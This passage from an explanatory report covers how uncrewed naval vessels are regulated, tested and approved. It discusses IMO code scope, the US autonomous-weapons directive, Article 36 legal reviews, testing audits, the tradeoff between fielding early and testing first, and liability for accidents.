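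The country of registration may let a ship start operating before its full-scale test by issuing a provisional certificate once the ship's individual systems have passed their tests. The certificate covers only a set area and period, and extra protections must be in place. Software updates that may affect security or stability can require a new survey. If a control centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may have to review the approval.

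### What the code leaves out

The code covers cargo ships under the main international safety convention, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The code is for surface ships, so it does not cover underwater vehicles.

It also excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. Lawyers disagree about whether a vessel with nobody aboard can be a warship, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew. A navy's USV is outside the code either way, because it would still be a government ship on non-commercial service. The same exclusion covers the kind of work that NOAA's research boat was doing on Lake Erie, although NOAA is a civilian agency.

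A navy still has to follow the collision regulations, and it could choose to adopt parts of the code. But a tanker crew that meets a naval USV has no certificate to rely on.

### Which weapons the American directive covers

The main American policy on armed autonomous vessels is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including armed vehicles under remote control, but not to unarmed vehicles or mines. It therefore covers a Corsair carrying explosives but not an unarmed one picking up soldiers.

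The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, such as a particular flotilla. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticises the term "specific group" as vague. An operator might select four landing craft that scatter among fishing boats before the USV arrives 20 minutes later. Just Security describes a similar case with tanks and finds it unclear whether the weapon may then search for the tanks one by one.

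The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a commander may exercise that judgment before launch. Many people assume that the United States requires a human "in the loop" for every attack, but the directive has never contained that phrase or banned autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision.

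In June 2026 a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. That describes current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive. The same report says that a targeting doctrine approved in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

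### Tests, approvals and waivers

The directive requires realistic testing, including against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get instructions from the operator. Developers must retest the software after changes. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so each programme has to decide what rate is acceptable.

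An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree each time. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. Some weapons that defend crewed ships and bases under an operator's supervision are also exempt, and the 2023 revision added weapons that defend uncrewed vessels under the same supervision. These defensive weapons may select objects as targets, but not people.

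The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a boat whose operator picks the targets while the link works but which picks its own once the link fails. That boat has an autonomous mode and needs senior approval. Clark's "moving minefield" off Taiwan would probably need approval too. The directive excludes mines, but a boat that searches for troop ships and chases them does much more than a mine.

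The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. The Pentagon will not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many systems have passed, failed or received a waiver. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision made the procedure clearer, with a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits.

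President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. No new version appears to be public.

### Whether the weapon is lawful

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. The treaty lets each state choose its own procedure and does not require it to publish its reviews. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the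 Pentagon has had its own policy of legal reviews since the 1970s.

A reviewer of an explosive boat might start with a 1907 Hague convention, which prohibits torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target and unanchored contact mines that remain dangerous for more than an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Whether an explosive boat counts as either is unsettled, but the sea drone that reportedly exploded in the port of Constanța posed the same danger. A device that disarms the charge when the boat loses contact would reduce the danger, but an enemy could then disarm the boat by jamming it. A permission to attack that expires has the same weakness.

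For a boat that chooses its own targets, the harder legal question is whether it can tell military from civilian vessels. To answer it, a lawyer needs to know how often the software mistakes a ferry for a troop ship in the waters where the navy will use the boat. A fast legal review is therefore reliable only if the earlier tests were good.

The United Kingdom has ratified the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Its defence ministry, whose policy covers the Royal Navy, said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It considers weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This policy is stricter on paper than the American directive, which allows such weapons after senior review. But the ministry did not say how much involvement each context requires, so the difference may be small in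 practice. For example, a commander who sets the area and type of target before launch might count as involved.

### What official testers and auditors have found

A navy mostly relies on its own evidence when it accepts a vehicle, so outside audits are valuable. In the United States, the Pentagon's operational test office judges whether equipment works under realistic conditions, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits programmes for Congress.

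The test office's most telling case is the Remote Minehunting System, which used a semi-submersible vehicle to tow a sonar. The Navy required the system to run for an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to end a mission. In 2015 the test office estimated the vehicle's average at about 25 hours and found no statistical evidence of recent improvement. The Navy had been preparing to buy more of the vehicles, but it dropped them in 2016 after well over a decade of development.

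GAO reported in 2022 that the Orca submarine was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. One reason was that the Navy had not required Boeing to show it was ready to build the vehicles. The Navy received its first test vehicle in December 2023. Despite the delays, the Navy's May 2026 plan funds 16 Orcas through the 2031 budget year, according to ExecutiveGov.

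Congress also required the engines and generators for the planned large USV to run for 30 days without maintenance before the Navy could buy the vessel. This test is sensible for a ship without mechanics aboard, but it doesn't cover the software.

Outside scrutiny may be getting weaker. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous staff. In September 2026 he created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders have since set near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

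National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a joint task force that is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment together. A Senate proposal would also give a new command for autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests. Putting testers and users together should help engineers learn of faults quickly. But an organisation that exists to deploy these vehicles has a reason to judge them leniently, and a small test office will find it harder to check its judgements.

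### How the choice looked in 2026

The Corsair went from a test accident to combat in about a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | A boat hits a stalled one, apparently a Corsair, in a Navy test |
| December 2025 | The Navy awards Saronic a $392 million production contract |
| Late March 2026 | CENTCOM has the Corsair in the Middle East |
| June 2026 | A Corsair rescues two soldiers |
| July 2026 | Three Corsairs attack Bandar Abbas |

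ExecutiveGov reports that the Navy secretary at the time of the contract said the programme had gone from prototype to production in under 12 months. This is fast for a navy, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a required review. A naval base doesn't move, so operators could have selected the targets before launch. In that case the boats were probably semi-autonomous weapons and did not need senior approval. The Pentagon has not said how it classified them.

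The Navy took much longer with Seahawk, which it received in 2021. In *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, Seck (2026) reported the first deployment of a medium uncrewed vessel in October. If that vessel was Seahawk, as The Straits Times' source said, it had spent about five years in trials and exercises. The difference in pace is reasonable because a 135-foot ship can do far more damage in a collision than a 24-foot boat, and it has to work for months rather than for a single one-way attack.

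### Fielding early or testing first

Ukraine is the best example of fielding vehicles early. It sent explosive boats against Sevastopol in October 2022, the same year Russia launched its full-scale invasion. It added backup communication links after boats lost Starlink. By the end of 2024 it was arming boats with missiles and claimed to have shot down helicopters with them. No test range could have shown how Russia would respond at each stage. The boats cost about $250,000 each, Dawn reports, and Ukraine had few other ways to attack the Russian fleet.

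The United States may not be able to copy this approach. Ukraine's boats are mostly remotely controlled, so an operator can often notice a fault and work around it. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, costing up to a few million dollars each. The maker of the GARC was building dozens a month in the summer of the two accidents off California. If a serious flaw turns up after hundreds of boats are in service, the Navy has to repair or ground them all.

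Those who favour fuller testing can also argue that early use shows an enemy how the boats work. Above all, early use can endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as fishing crews. Those who favour early fielding can reply that waiting also leads to deaths, because sailors have to do the dangerous work in the meantime.

A September 2026 Pentagon memorandum makes that second argument official policy for defences against drone aircraft, though not for vessels. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders have to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Officials should issue interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and complete legal reviews of weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, which discourages pointless delay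 but also gives officials a reason to approve doubtful cases.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the alternative. Suppose further testing would take two months, in which a navy needs 60 patrols. After 100 clean trial runs, the boat could still have a serious accident on up to 3% of patrols. If one accident in 20 kills a bystander, the expected number of deaths is at most

60 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.09.

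In wartime, a crewed boat with four people aboard might have a 0.5% chance of being lost with everyone on each patrol. The expected number of deaths is then

60 × 0.005 × 4 = 1.2,

and sending the uncrewed boat early saves lives. In peacetime the chance of losing the crewed boat might be 0.001%, which gives 0.0024 deaths, and the navy should finish its tests. The accident and loss rates are invented, and the sum treats a sailor's death and a fisherman's as equal, although only the sailor accepted the danger.

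| What matters | Favours fielding early | Favours testing first |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative | Crews would go under fire | Crewed boats can do the job safely |
| People nearby | Civilian ships have left | The strait is busy |
| Control | An operator can take over | The boat is alone for hours |
| Learning | Boats return with their logs | Failed boats sink or disappear |
| Repairs | Engineers can fix a fault in days | A fix needs new hardware across the fleet |

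A navy can also field a boat in stages, much as the civil code allows with provisional certificates. The patrol boat could begin unarmed, in daylight, away from the shipping lane and with an operator watching. The navy would remove one restriction at a time as evidence accumulated. This works only if commanders respect the restrictions, which is hardest in an emergency, when they most want to use the boat.

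### Who answers for an accepted risk

Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, the level of a remaining risk determines which official can accept it. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes can accept serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official can accept high risks. A representative of the equipment's future users must also agree to any serious or high risk.

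This works poorly when officials leave. Dawn reports that in the summer of 2025 the Navy's acquisition office for uncrewed vessels was under review, and the Navy had dismissed the office's leader after an inspector general upheld a complaint against him. A successor can't defend or reconsider a decision without knowing the evidence behind it. Officials should therefore record who made each acceptance, which tests it relied on, where the boat may operate, and when the approval expires.

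The commander who sends the boat out is responsible for using it within those limits. If the approval excludes fog and the commander sends the boat into fog, the official who signed the approval is not to blame. If nobody told the commander about the limit, someone higher in the chain of command is at fault. When the boat harms someone through a software error that nobody foresaw, a court may be unable to convict anyone, since crimes generally require intent or serious negligence. The state is still responsible under international law for what its vessel did.

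The manufacturer may have some protection from liability. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that hides a failed test therefore risks losing this defence.

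If a naval USV sinks a fisherman's boat, his only recourse may be a claim against the state that owns the USV. That state also holds the logs, the test results and the record of who accepted the risk, and it can keep all of them secret.
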